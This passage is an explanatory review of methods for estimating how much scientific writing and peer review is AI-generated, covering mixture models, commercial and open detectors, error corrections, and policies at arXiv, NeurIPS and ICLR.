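A corpus with these counts would again give an estimate of 20%. Multiplying the word probabilities assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of text. That is not true of real prose, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification adds some error.

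### Why a corpus is easier to judge than a sentence

Almost 98% of the sentences in the table contain neither word. An LLM wrote 19% of those, close to the 20% in the whole corpus, so the absence of both words gives almost no evidence of who wrote a sentence. Labelling every sentence that contains "crucial" but not the other word as AI-generated would be wrong 45% of the time.

The mixture model avoids this problem because it uses only the total number of sentences containing "crucial", without classifying each of the 1,800 as human or LLM text. That total is predictable in a large corpus. In a corpus of 1,000 sentences, chance variation in the count of "crucial" would give the estimate a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 100,000 sentences, the standard error is about one point, and using a vocabulary of thousands of words reduces it further.

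However, a larger corpus does not correct a wrong value of p or r. If the LLMs that authors used put "crucial" in 3% of sentences instead of the assumed 5%, the correct answer in the one-word example would be 0.008 / 0.02, or 40%. More data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer of 20%.

### Tests on blends of known proportion

To test the model, Liang and colleagues mixed LLM reviews with pre-ChatGPT human reviews from three AI conferences, varying the LLM share from 0% to 25%. The model's estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a smaller robotics conference whose reviews were not used to fit the model.

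They also tried classifying each sentence and counting the results. RADAR, a public detector, flagged more than 99% of the sentences whether the blend contained no LLM text or 25%. Another, Deepfake Text Detect, flagged about 0.2% in both cases. A classifier they trained on their own samples did better, but its estimate for ICLR was 18.8% when the true share was 25%. The test was hard for the public detectors, which had probably been trained on general web text and were applied here to single sentences from reviews.

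For papers, Liang and colleagues made the test more demanding by fitting the model to text from 2020 and evaluating it on blends made from 3,000 papers dated between January and November 2022. The error stayed below 3.5 percentage points in every field, for both abstracts and introductions, so ordinary changes in scientific writing over one or two years did little to reduce the model's accuracy.

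The model's estimates were too high when a blend contained little LLM text and too low when it contained a lot. In the ICLR test, it estimated 1.6% for a blend with no LLM text, 10.5% for one with 10%, and 23.3% for one with 25%. Researchers therefore can't correct a high estimate by subtracting the false positives. The estimate for a blend with 20% LLM text was 19.0%, and subtracting 1.6 points would make it less accurate.

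The tests in both studies also stopped at 25% LLM text. If the ICLR errors followed the same linear trend beyond that point, the estimate for a corpus with 60% LLM text would be about 54%.

### Papers up to September 2024

The 2025 study covered 1,121,912 papers dated from January 2020 to September 2024. About 861,000 came from arXiv, 205,000 from bioRxiv and 56,000 from 15 journals in the Nature portfolio. The researchers drew up to 2,000 papers a month from each source or arXiv field, and made a separate estimate for each month. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that an LLM had substantially modified. The November 2022 figures are false positives.

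| Source | Abstracts, November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |

The increase began about five months after ChatGPT's release. In computer science, the estimates were higher for abstracts, introductions, conclusions and discussions of related work than for sections on methods and experiments.

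The low figures for mathematics and the Nature journals are less certain than the high ones. The estimate for mathematics introductions, 4.1%, is close to the false positive rate in abstracts, so it is only weak evidence that mathematicians were using LLMs to write introductions. The rise for computer science, by contrast, is about six times the largest error in the tests.

Liang and colleagues compared groups of computer science papers to see where LLM text was most common. The figures in this comparison are for abstracts from September 2024.

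- **Frequent authors:** The estimate was 22.9% when the first author had posted at least three preprints as first author in 2023, and 20.0% when the first author had posted two or fewer.
- **Crowded topics:** The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how far each abstract was from its nearest neighbour. The estimate was 23.0% for the half with closer neighbours and 18.7% for the other half.
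- **Short papers:** The estimate was 22.0% for papers of up to 5,000 words and 19.3% for longer ones.

The researchers suggest that pressure to publish quickly could explain all three patterns. However, the differences are only three or four points, and the patterns are correlations. The first two held within each of the three largest subfields, including machine learning and computer vision, so they are less likely to reflect only differences between subfields. The pattern for length did not appear in papers on language processing.

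The crowding could also arise because LLMs make abstracts more alike. To separate the two explanations, the researchers measured how close 2023 papers were to 2022 papers. Papers with high and low LLM use were about equally close to the earlier work, so their topics seem to have been about equally crowded before LLMs came into use. The gap between the two groups was wider when the researchers compared the 2023 papers with one another. This favours the explanation that LLMs caused some of the similarity, although the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

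All of these figures are out of date, because the share of biomedical abstracts in which Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use was more than twice as high in December 2025 as in 2024 as a whole.

### A different machine sample, a different answer

Geng and Trotta's estimate of 35% for computer science abstracts from early 2024 was twice the 17.5% that Liang and colleagues reported. Growing use can't explain the difference, because Geng and Trotta's most recent papers dated from mid-October 2023 to early January 2024, slightly earlier than the February papers behind the 17.5%.

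Geng and Trotta also compared real abstracts with a blend of human and LLM text, but used average word counts instead of the probability of each sentence. They had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT and recorded how much each word's frequency changed, including words that became less common. In computer science abstracts, "is" fell from 2.01 to 1.73 occurrences per abstract after revision, while "significant" rose from 0.09 to 0.18.

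Suppose that "is" occurs 1.91 times in the average new abstract and "significant" 0.12 times. The count for "is" has fallen by 0.10, out of the 0.28 that ChatGPT's revision would produce, which implies that 36% of the text has been through an LLM. For "significant" the rise is 0.03 out of 0.09, which implies 33%. Let h be the observed change for each word and x the change that ChatGPT produces. Geng and Trotta combined the words by least squares:

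a = Σ(h × x) / Σ(x²)

For these two words the result is 0.0307 / 0.0865, or about 35%. "Is" affects this result much more than "significant" does because its change is larger in absolute terms.

They showed that random noise tends to push this estimate up, and that the bias is smallest for common words whose frequency ChatGPT changes strongly. They therefore chose words that gave accurate estimates on blends of real and revised abstracts. On real abstracts, the method gave estimates near zero until 2023. By the end of the period, the estimates were between 10% and 20% for astrophysics and condensed matter physics, and much lower for mathematics.

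Geng and Trotta's estimate, like the Stanford-led group's, is a share of text, although they described it as a share of abstracts. Their formula gives 50% whether authors completely revise half of the abstracts or revise half of the text in every abstract.

#### Polishing compared with drafting

The larger difference is in how the LLM produced each sample. Geng and Trotta asked it to revise existing sentences, while Liang and colleagues asked it to write new paragraphs from an outline, a task that gives it more freedom to choose words.

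In the earlier example, "crucial" appeared in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences. Suppose that 5% is the rate when an LLM writes from an outline, and that the rate is only 2.6% when it polishes human text. If the word appears in 1.8% of new sentences, comparing them with the outline-based sample gives an estimated LLM share of 0.008 / 0.04, or 20%. Comparing them with the polished sample gives 0.008 / 0.016, or 50%. The first estimate assumes that authors used LLMs to draft, and the second assumes that they used them to polish. If most of them polished, 20% is far too low an estimate of the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or edited.

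Liang and colleagues' estimate is best read as the amount of LLM-drafted text that would produce the observed vocabulary. They did not intend to count light polishing, and a check with proofread abstracts confirmed that their model mostly ignores it. Geng and Trotta's estimate is the equivalent amount of text revised with their prompt, "Revise the following sentences". They warn that it could exceed 100% if researchers used prompts that changed the wording more.

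Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models. That is probably the main reason, since the gap is in the expected direction. But they did not rerun either estimate with the other team's LLM sample, and the teams also used different words and formulas, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

#### What happened when the prompt or model changed

Both teams tested how their estimates changed when the LLM text in a blend came from a different prompt. Geng and Trotta created test abstracts with the instruction "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper". Most of their estimates were too high, probably because the new prompt changed the wording more. The errors were small when the blend contained little LLM text and grew as the proportion of LLM text rose.

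Liang and colleagues ran several such tests on reviews. The table shows the estimates for blends made with human reviews from ICLR 2023.

| LLM text in the blend | No LLM text | 10% LLM text | 25% LLM text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt as the LLM sample | 1.6% | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| Different prompt | 1.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| Reviews expanded from an outline | 1.6% | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 text, with an LLM sample from GPT-3.5 | 3.6% | 14.7% | 28.9% |

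Changing the prompt made little difference here, but both prompts asked for a complete review, so the LLM chose the wording, as it does when it expands an outline. None of these blends contained text that an LLM had moderately polished, the case that matters most for comparing the two teams' estimates.

Changing the model had a larger effect. When the researchers built the LLM sample with GPT-3.5 and tested it on text from its successor, GPT-4, the estimates were up to 5.4 points too high across the three conferences, apparently because GPT-4 used the telltale adjectives even more than GPT-3.5 did. A newer model that used them less would make the estimates too low. Liang and colleagues therefore advise building the sample with the LLM that authors most likely used at the time, which becomes harder as authors use a wider range of models and versions.

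Comparing estimates from different kinds of words can also reveal a poor fit. If both samples matched the real text, adjectives, verbs and nouns should all produce similar estimates. For ICLR 2024 reviews, the estimates were roughly similar, ranging from 9.1% for adverbs to 13.5% for verbs. For EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, they ranged from 11.7% for adverbs to 25.5% for nouns. Part of that spread may reflect how EMNLP's reviewers normally write, because the human sample came entirely from ICLR and no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT were available. The published EMNLP estimate of 16.9% has a reported margin of half a percentage point, but that margin covers only sampling error, so the estimate is much less certain than it suggests.

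#### Later use of the model

Researchers still use the mixture model. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied it to individual papers and reviews from AI conferences, using text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as the LLM sample. They acknowledge that the method may therefore miss text from other LLMs, such as Claude and Gemini, but expect the effect to be minor because GPT-4o dominated the market at the time.

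They classified a paper as LLM-assisted if the estimate for its full text was above 15%. Only 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers met that threshold. This is surprisingly low compared with the 19.6% of sentences in computer science introductions that the 2025 study reported for September 2024, shortly before the conference's submission deadline. Even if those 3.3% of papers were entirely LLM text and every other paper were at the threshold, the average would be just under 18%.

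Full papers include long sections on methods and experiments, where LLM text was less common, and this explains part of the gap. ICLR's authors may also differ from computer scientists in general. The choice of LLM sample could account for some of the gap as well, but the two published figures do not show how much.

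## Classifying single documents and correcting the count

A mixture model estimates how much of a corpus came from an LLM without classifying individual sentences, whereas a detector classifies one text at a time. Journals and conferences use detectors because they must decide on individual manuscripts. Researchers can also run a detector on thousands of papers and count the ones it flags, but that count is not an estimate of prevalence, because every detector flags some human papers and misses some AI-assisted ones.

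### Scoring how predictable a text is

An LLM writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one of the more likely ones, so its text tends to consist of words that a language model would predict. The simplest detectors use a language model to calculate the probability of each word in a text, given the words before it, and average the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average log-likelihood suggests that an LLM wrote the text.

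However, some human text is also very predictable. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which language models predict well because it was in their training data.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a method that compares each word with the alternatives at the same position. Suppose a language model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A word drawn at random according to these probabilities has an expected log-probability of −1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The score for a whole text is:

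score = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

If a text has 100 such positions and uses the most likely word 60 times, the second 25 times and the third 15 times, its score is about 2. If the counts are 40, 30 and 30, the score is about −2.5. A researcher chooses a threshold and treats texts that score above it as AI-generated.

Binoculars, another free detector, uses two related language models. It calculates how improbable the text is under the first model, then divides that by how improbable the words the second model would predict are, on average, under the first. A low ratio suggests that an LLM wrote the text. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less than it affects a simple log-likelihood.

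These methods need no examples of AI-generated text, but they perform poorly on scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions rewrite abstracts from the journal PNAS. When they set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version.

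### Classifiers trained on examples

Companies such as Pangram Labs, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell detectors. Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram Labs, report that they started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including three million scientific papers, to train theirs. For each document in an initial training set, an LLM wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of similar length, so that the classifier could not just learn which topics LLMs prefer.

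They then ran the classifier on the rest of the human documents to find ones it wrongly flagged. They added a sample of these and new mirrors to the training set, then retrained the classifier. On scientific papers kept out of training, the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector flags, fell from 1.54% to 0.04%.

GPTZero's original detector measured how predictable a text was and how much that varied from one part to the next. According to *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), an early version correctly classified 98.1% of human abstracts but only 24.3% of those generated by ChatGPT. The company now also trains its detector on human texts and AI-generated counterparts. The detector returns one of three labels, "human", "mixed" or "AI", and a confidence level.

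Pangram divides a long document into windows of 250 to 350 words by default and calculates a probability of LLM use for each. In one common setup, it flags windows with a probability above 0.75 and scores the paper by the percentage of windows flagged. A paper with 5 flagged windows out of 20 scores 25%. This score can differ from the percentage of words an LLM wrote, because any window, flagged or not, can contain both human and LLM sentences.

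*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes the same point about the percentages from Pangram 4.1. It also notes that, according to the company's documentation, the detector is not intended for AI translations or reference lists, and extracting text from PDFs can cause errors. Researchers who screen papers have to deal with all three.

### Grading the amount of editing

Early versions of Pangram gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, even if an LLM had only polished it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Pangram Labs, developed *EditLens* to measure the amount of AI editing on a continuous scale.

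They collected human-written texts and had LLMs edit them, using a list of 303 instructions that ranged from correcting mistakes to rewriting. They then measured how much each edited version differed from the original. One measure converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their content and calculates the distance between them. They trained a model to predict this distance from the edited version alone, because a journal or researcher rarely has the original.

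EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of test texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the older Pangram classifier. On average, an LLM's edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 but lowered the score of an AI-generated text by only 0.05. These results come from the detector's developers, who describe testing it on product reviews, stories, news and educational web pages, but not on research papers. Pangram has used EditLens commercially since version 3.0.

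Quite different texts can get the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the total amount of editing by multiplying the share of the text edited by the intensity of the edits. The result is 0.2 if an LLM lightly edits 80% of a paper, at an intensity of 0.25, and also if it rewrites only 20% of it completely. *MixDetect* therefore scores individual words, which makes it possible to distinguish a paper polished throughout from one with a single AI-generated section.

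A researcher who wants to count papers must still choose a cutoff. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses one version of EditLens and treats scores below 0.16 as human and scores above 0.63 as AI-generated. The cutoff affects the errors as well as the count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. The false-positive rate was very low for the "AI" label alone, but about ten times higher when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results were included.

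### From a flagged share to a true share

Let t be the true share of papers with the property sought, such as being AI-generated, and f the share that the detector flags. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of papers with the property that it flags, and e its false-positive rate. The flagged papers consist of correct flags and false ones:

f = t·s + (1 − t)·e

This is the word-count equation with a detector's flag in place of a marker word, and the same algebra gives:

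t = (f − e) / (s − e)

Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 32% of papers, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a sensitivity of 85%. The true share is (0.32 − 0.004) / (0.85 − 0.004), or about 37%. The flagged share is too low because the detector misses many more AI-generated papers than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

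Now suppose the detector flags 2% of papers and has a false-positive rate of 1.5%. With the same sensitivity, the true share is 0.005 / 0.835, or 0.6%. In a set of 10,000 papers, about 60 would be AI-generated, and the detector would flag 51 of them. It would also flag 149 human-written papers, so about three-quarters of its 200 flags would be wrong.

| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True share |
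|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.4% | 85% | 37% |
| 32% | 1.5% | 85% | 37% |
| 32% | 0.4% | 60% | 53% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 85% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 60% | 0.9% |

When a detector flags many papers, a small error in its false-positive rate barely changes the corrected count, but an error in its sensitivity can change the count a lot. The false-positive rate matters more when the detector flags few papers.

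#### Sensitivity to what?

A detector's sensitivity depends on how AI was used. In the invented set of 100 papers described earlier, 40 had no LLM text, 40 were polished by an LLM, 15 had an LLM-drafted introduction and discussion, and five were almost entirely AI-generated. Suppose a detector flags none of the papers without LLM text, 5% of the polished ones, 60% of those with drafted sections, and all five of the almost entirely generated ones. It then flags 2 + 9 + 5 = 16 papers.

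If the researcher wants the share of papers with any AI-assisted text, it is 60%, and the detector's sensitivity is 16 out of 60, or 27%. If the researcher wants the share that is mostly AI-generated, it is 5%, and 11 of the 16 flags are false positives. A researcher who assumes no false positives and a sensitivity of nearly 100%, based on a test on fully generated text, would report 16%, which matches neither share. The right values of s and e depend on how authors use LLMs, which is usually unknown.

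#### Counts and accusations

The formula corrects a total but can't identify which flags are wrong. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, point out that when few people break a rule, even a strong detector can flag more people who followed it than people who broke it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 authors break a rule, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the rule-breakers and 99 of the others. A researcher can still estimate from these 189 flags that 1% of authors broke the rule, but an editor who rejected all 189 papers would be wrong about more than half of them.

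Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also object to how conferences use the scores. The probability that an author broke the rule depends on the score, what the rule permits and how common violations are, so a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% probability of a violation. They want detectors to report the probability of a specific violation, along with the assumptions and test data behind it.

### What old papers can test

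As with the other methods, papers from before ChatGPT are a good way to measure false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 PNAS abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and it flagged one.

Small samples give weaker assurance that a detector's false-positive rate is low. If the detector flags none of n human-written papers, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A test with no errors on 200 human-written texts is therefore compatible with a rate of 1.5%, which was enough to ruin the estimate in the second worked example.

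Testing on old papers can also make a detector look better than it is. Pangram's developers drew its training examples from a pool that included three million scientific papers from 2021 or earlier, and added documents from that pool that the detector had wrongly flagged. If the test papers were among the training examples, a low false-positive rate partly reflects the detector's training on those papers. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in their own test, which used public reviews from 2017 and earlier, in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. The test on PNAS abstracts may have the same problem.

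Applicants' files are normally confidential, so the companies are unlikely to have trained on the admissions essays. This makes the low false-positive rates for the "AI" label reassuring, although application essays are very different from research papers.

Old papers cannot be used to measure sensitivity because they contain no LLM text. Measuring it requires text generated by the LLMs that authors currently use, in the ways that authors use them.

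#### Newer LLMs

Nakajima and Mizuno tested how quickly sensitivity can change. They trained their own detectors on abstracts that LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had rewritten, and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on the same LLM version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites from each of 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, but only 26.6% of those from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

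These failures coincided with large changes in vocabulary. Across all pairs of LLM versions, a detector trained on one version tended to recognise the other less well when their word frequencies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). The time between versions alone was a poor predictor of failure. For example, a detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8.

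Retraining on every version only partly solved the problem. Together, 23 separate detectors caught nearly all the rewrites when a flag from any one was enough, but they also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If a detector's sensitivity falls while its false-positive rate stays the same, it flags a smaller share of documents even if authors use LLMs as much as before. A researcher could then mistake authors' switch to a new LLM for a decline in AI use.

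#### How Pangram and GPTZero compare

Other independent tests have found that both commercial detectors recognise fully AI-generated text well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested them on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and on new texts from recent LLMs, and neither made an error. Saha and colleagues used peer reviews, which are about as long as one Pangram window.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI text detected |
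|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?*, mixed genres | Pangram | 0% | 100% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, mixed genres | GPTZero | 0% | 100% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Pangram | 0% | 98.3% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | GPTZero | 1% | 95.8% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.2% | 70% |

The figures in the last column are for text that an LLM generated in full. Polished text is harder to classify. Pangram labelled 3.1% of LLM-polished human reviews as AI-generated.

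The two companies' detectors also disagree more on real articles than these results suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and ten of the second as AI or mixed. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote these articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

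### arXiv's rule on review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise existing research, and position papers argue for a point of view. arXiv explained, in a statement quoted by HKUST Library, that LLMs had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". According to 404 Media, arXiv described many of the submissions as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv did not publish figures on how many were AI-generated.

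Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tried to supply them in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, released in January. They collected titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025 and used an LLM to separate reviews and position papers from other papers. On 140 papers they had labelled by hand, the LLM found 91% of the reviews, and 93% of the papers it classified as reviews were reviews.

They then estimated AI use in two ways. They used the mixture model that Liang and colleagues had developed for peer reviews, which relies on how often adjectives appear. They also ran Pangram on 100 papers a month from each field, using free credits from the company, and counted a paper as AI-generated if Pangram labelled its title and abstract "possibly", "likely" or "highly likely" AI.

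On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram produced no false positives. The mixture model estimated 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, perhaps because review authors already used many of the adjectives that are common in LLM text. Elazar and Antoniak corrected the mixture model's later estimates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, assuming a sensitivity of 100%. For reviews from 2023 to 2025, the correction lowered the estimate from about 32% to 21.4%.

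This formula suits a detector better than it suits a mixture model. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the mixture model's overestimate disappeared as the share of LLM text rose, so the corrected figure for reviews may be too low.

| Computer science papers, 2025 | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number on arXiv | 12,133 | 141,775 |
| Mixture model, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% |
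| Flagged by Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| AI-generated papers, mixture model | 3,420 | 26,736 |
| AI-generated papers, Pangram | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Both methods support arXiv's claim that AI-generated text is more common in review papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, so most AI-generated papers are not reviews. Pangram counted nearly six times as many AI-generated papers outside the restricted categories as within them. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

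The Pangram figures are only approximate. The 2025 sample contained only about 100 reviews, so the 43.3% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The published counts also don't quite match the published percentages, since 4,783 is 39% of the reviews and 26,801 is 19% of the other papers. The percentages would give about 5,250 reviews and 33,000 other papers, still a ratio of about six to one.

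Calling a paper "AI-generated" is also a strong claim when Pangram has classified only its title and abstract. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged 57.9% of them. They did not check papers whose abstracts had passed, so they could not find papers with a human-written abstract and AI-generated sections. Among full texts from 2025, Pangram flagged 26% of review papers and 16% of other papers.

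The argument about moderators' time is weaker than the comparison of totals. Review papers were 8% of all the papers but 15% of those counted as AI-generated using Pangram, so the rule targets a group in which AI-generated papers are more common. The study also covers only papers that arXiv posted. Moderators spend time on rejected submissions too, but Elazar and Antoniak could not obtain data on those. If moderators were already rejecting many poor review papers, the posted papers would understate the work that review papers cause.

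Elazar and Antoniak's finding about which fields the rule affects does not depend on AI detection. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society, a category that includes research on education and the social effects of technology. The share was 23.4% in Software Engineering and 2.4% in Computer Vision. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half of its papers. That is the maximum, because authors can still post a review once a journal or conference accepts it, though it would appear on arXiv months later.

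### Flagged passages in biomedical papers

Counting whole papers can miss AI-generated sections in otherwise human-written work. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, posted in January 2026, the biologist Richard She used Pangram to look for AI-generated passages in papers from 13 biomedical journals, excluding methods sections.

Pangram flagged no passages in 1,000 papers from 2021 and very few in papers from 2022 to 2024. Of the 5,077 papers from 2025, 12.4% had at least one flagged passage. Most of these had only a few, and Pangram classified six papers as fully AI-generated. It flagged passages in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions and 7.4% of those from US institutions.

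The flags also clustered by laboratory. Richard She examined 18 other 2025 papers with the same senior authors as the six flagged as fully AI-generated, and Pangram classified only two of the 18 as entirely human. Random errors would not produce this pattern. It could come from an unusual writing style shared within a laboratory, although Pangram's clean results on papers from 2021 make that less likely.

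The 12.4% is far below Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had signs of LLM use. The samples differ, as Richard She's includes several highly selective journals, but the larger reason is probably that the methods differ in what they can detect. If Pangram made no false positives and flagged about one in six AI-assisted papers (0.124 / 0.77), the two figures would agree. That rate would be plausible if most authors used LLMs for polishing.

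Richard She's test of sensitivity cannot settle this because it did not include polishing. He removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten papers from 2021 and had LLMs write a replacement based on the rest of the paper. Pangram classified every section from three of the LLMs as fully AI-generated. For GPT-5.1, which was only weeks old at the time, it classified seven of ten abstracts, eight of ten introductions and nine of ten discussions that way. The 12.4% is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the share of papers in which an LLM wrote a passage. It does not establish the share of polished papers.

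### From one passage to a whole paper

A detector's error rate for papers depends on both its error rate for passages and the number of passages that must be flagged to count a paper. Suppose a paper has 20 passages and a detector wrongly flags 3% of passages, with independent errors. If one flagged passage is enough to count the paper, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. If at least half of the passages must be flagged, the chance is less than one in a billion.

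But errors in the same paper may not be independent. The detector may mistake one author's style for an LLM's on every page. If it wrongly flags every window from 3% of authors and none from the others, the false-positive rate for papers is 3% under both rules. Saha and colleagues therefore warn against applying their error rates for short reviews to full papers. Researchers have to measure the error rate on whole papers, using the same rule they use to count papers.

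This mattered when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to its 2026 position paper track. The track allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing but required them to write the papers substantially themselves. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that Pangram, with its default windows, flagged every window in 28.2% of the submissions. As a control, the chairs ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each paper.

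A flagged window of 300 words might contain only a little LLM text, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. Only 2.2% of submissions then had every window flagged. The shorter windows also made Pangram less sensitive. When the chairs tested it on ten papers generated entirely by ChatGPT, it flagged 91% of the windows on average, and no paper had every window flagged.

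The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, by combining the scores with other evidence.

| Share of windows flagged | Additional evidence | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected in the screening | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 |

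Requiring most windows to be flagged protects authors from scattered errors. The chairs' controls give less protection to authors who polished a whole paper with an LLM, as the rules allowed, because the FAccT papers contained no LLM polishing and the chairs tested permitted edits on only ten passages of 100 words each. Pangram flagged none of the edited versions, but a sample of ten can't rule out an error rate of up to 26%. Saha and colleagues think Pangram would be unlikely to flag most of a polished paper if its errors were independent, but they have no evidence on whether the errors are independent.

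Another 123 submissions had between 80% and 90% of their windows flagged. For these, the chairs asked the authors for a version history showing that they had developed the paper's content before using AI and had checked the text afterwards.

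## AI-written text in peer reviews

Conferences also run detectors on peer reviews, which are much shorter than papers. The reviews that Saha and colleagues tested averaged about 350 words, so a detector usually has one passage to analyze, compared with 20 or more in a paper.

Reviews are also formulaic. For its 2024, 2025 and 2026 meetings, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, asked every reviewer for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. Human reviews that follow the same form resemble one another, and they change when the form does. Gusev notes in *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) that ICLR changed its form in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2027. Reviews from before ChatGPT are therefore an imperfect guide to how people would fill in the later forms.

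Rules for reviewers tend to be stricter than rules for authors. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned LLM use in its 2025 reviews. ICLR 2026 let authors use an LLM to help draft a paper if they disclosed it. It let reviewers use one to correct or rephrase a review, but expected them to supply the content. Readers may therefore take a figure for AI-generated reviews as a count of rule-breakers, which they usually wouldn't do with a figure for papers.

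Most of the evidence comes from ICLR because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Few venues publish reviews at all, and NeurIPS and most journals with public reviews release only those of accepted papers. ICLR reviewers write in the autumn before each meeting, so they wrote the ICLR 2023 reviews before ChatGPT was released and the ICLR 2024 reviews in late 2023.

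### Reviews from the first year of ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the mixture model to reviews from four conferences. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that an LLM had substantially modified.

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CoRL (robotics) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no public reviews | 16.9% |

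For 15 journals in the Nature portfolio, the estimates of AI-written text in peer reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release were both within the model's margin of error for purely human text.

These figures are shares of text, not of reviewers. Proofreading with an LLM barely raises them, but they include nearly all the text of reviews that an LLM expanded from an outline. Liang and colleagues do not conclude that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews, because reviewers who had it expand their outlines would have produced the same figures.

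*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) estimated the share of reviews, rather than sentences, that were AI-assisted. The researchers ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being entirely human-written. This rule flagged 4,887 reviews, or 17.4%. It also wrongly flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, and subtracting these false positives left 15.8%. The researchers call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

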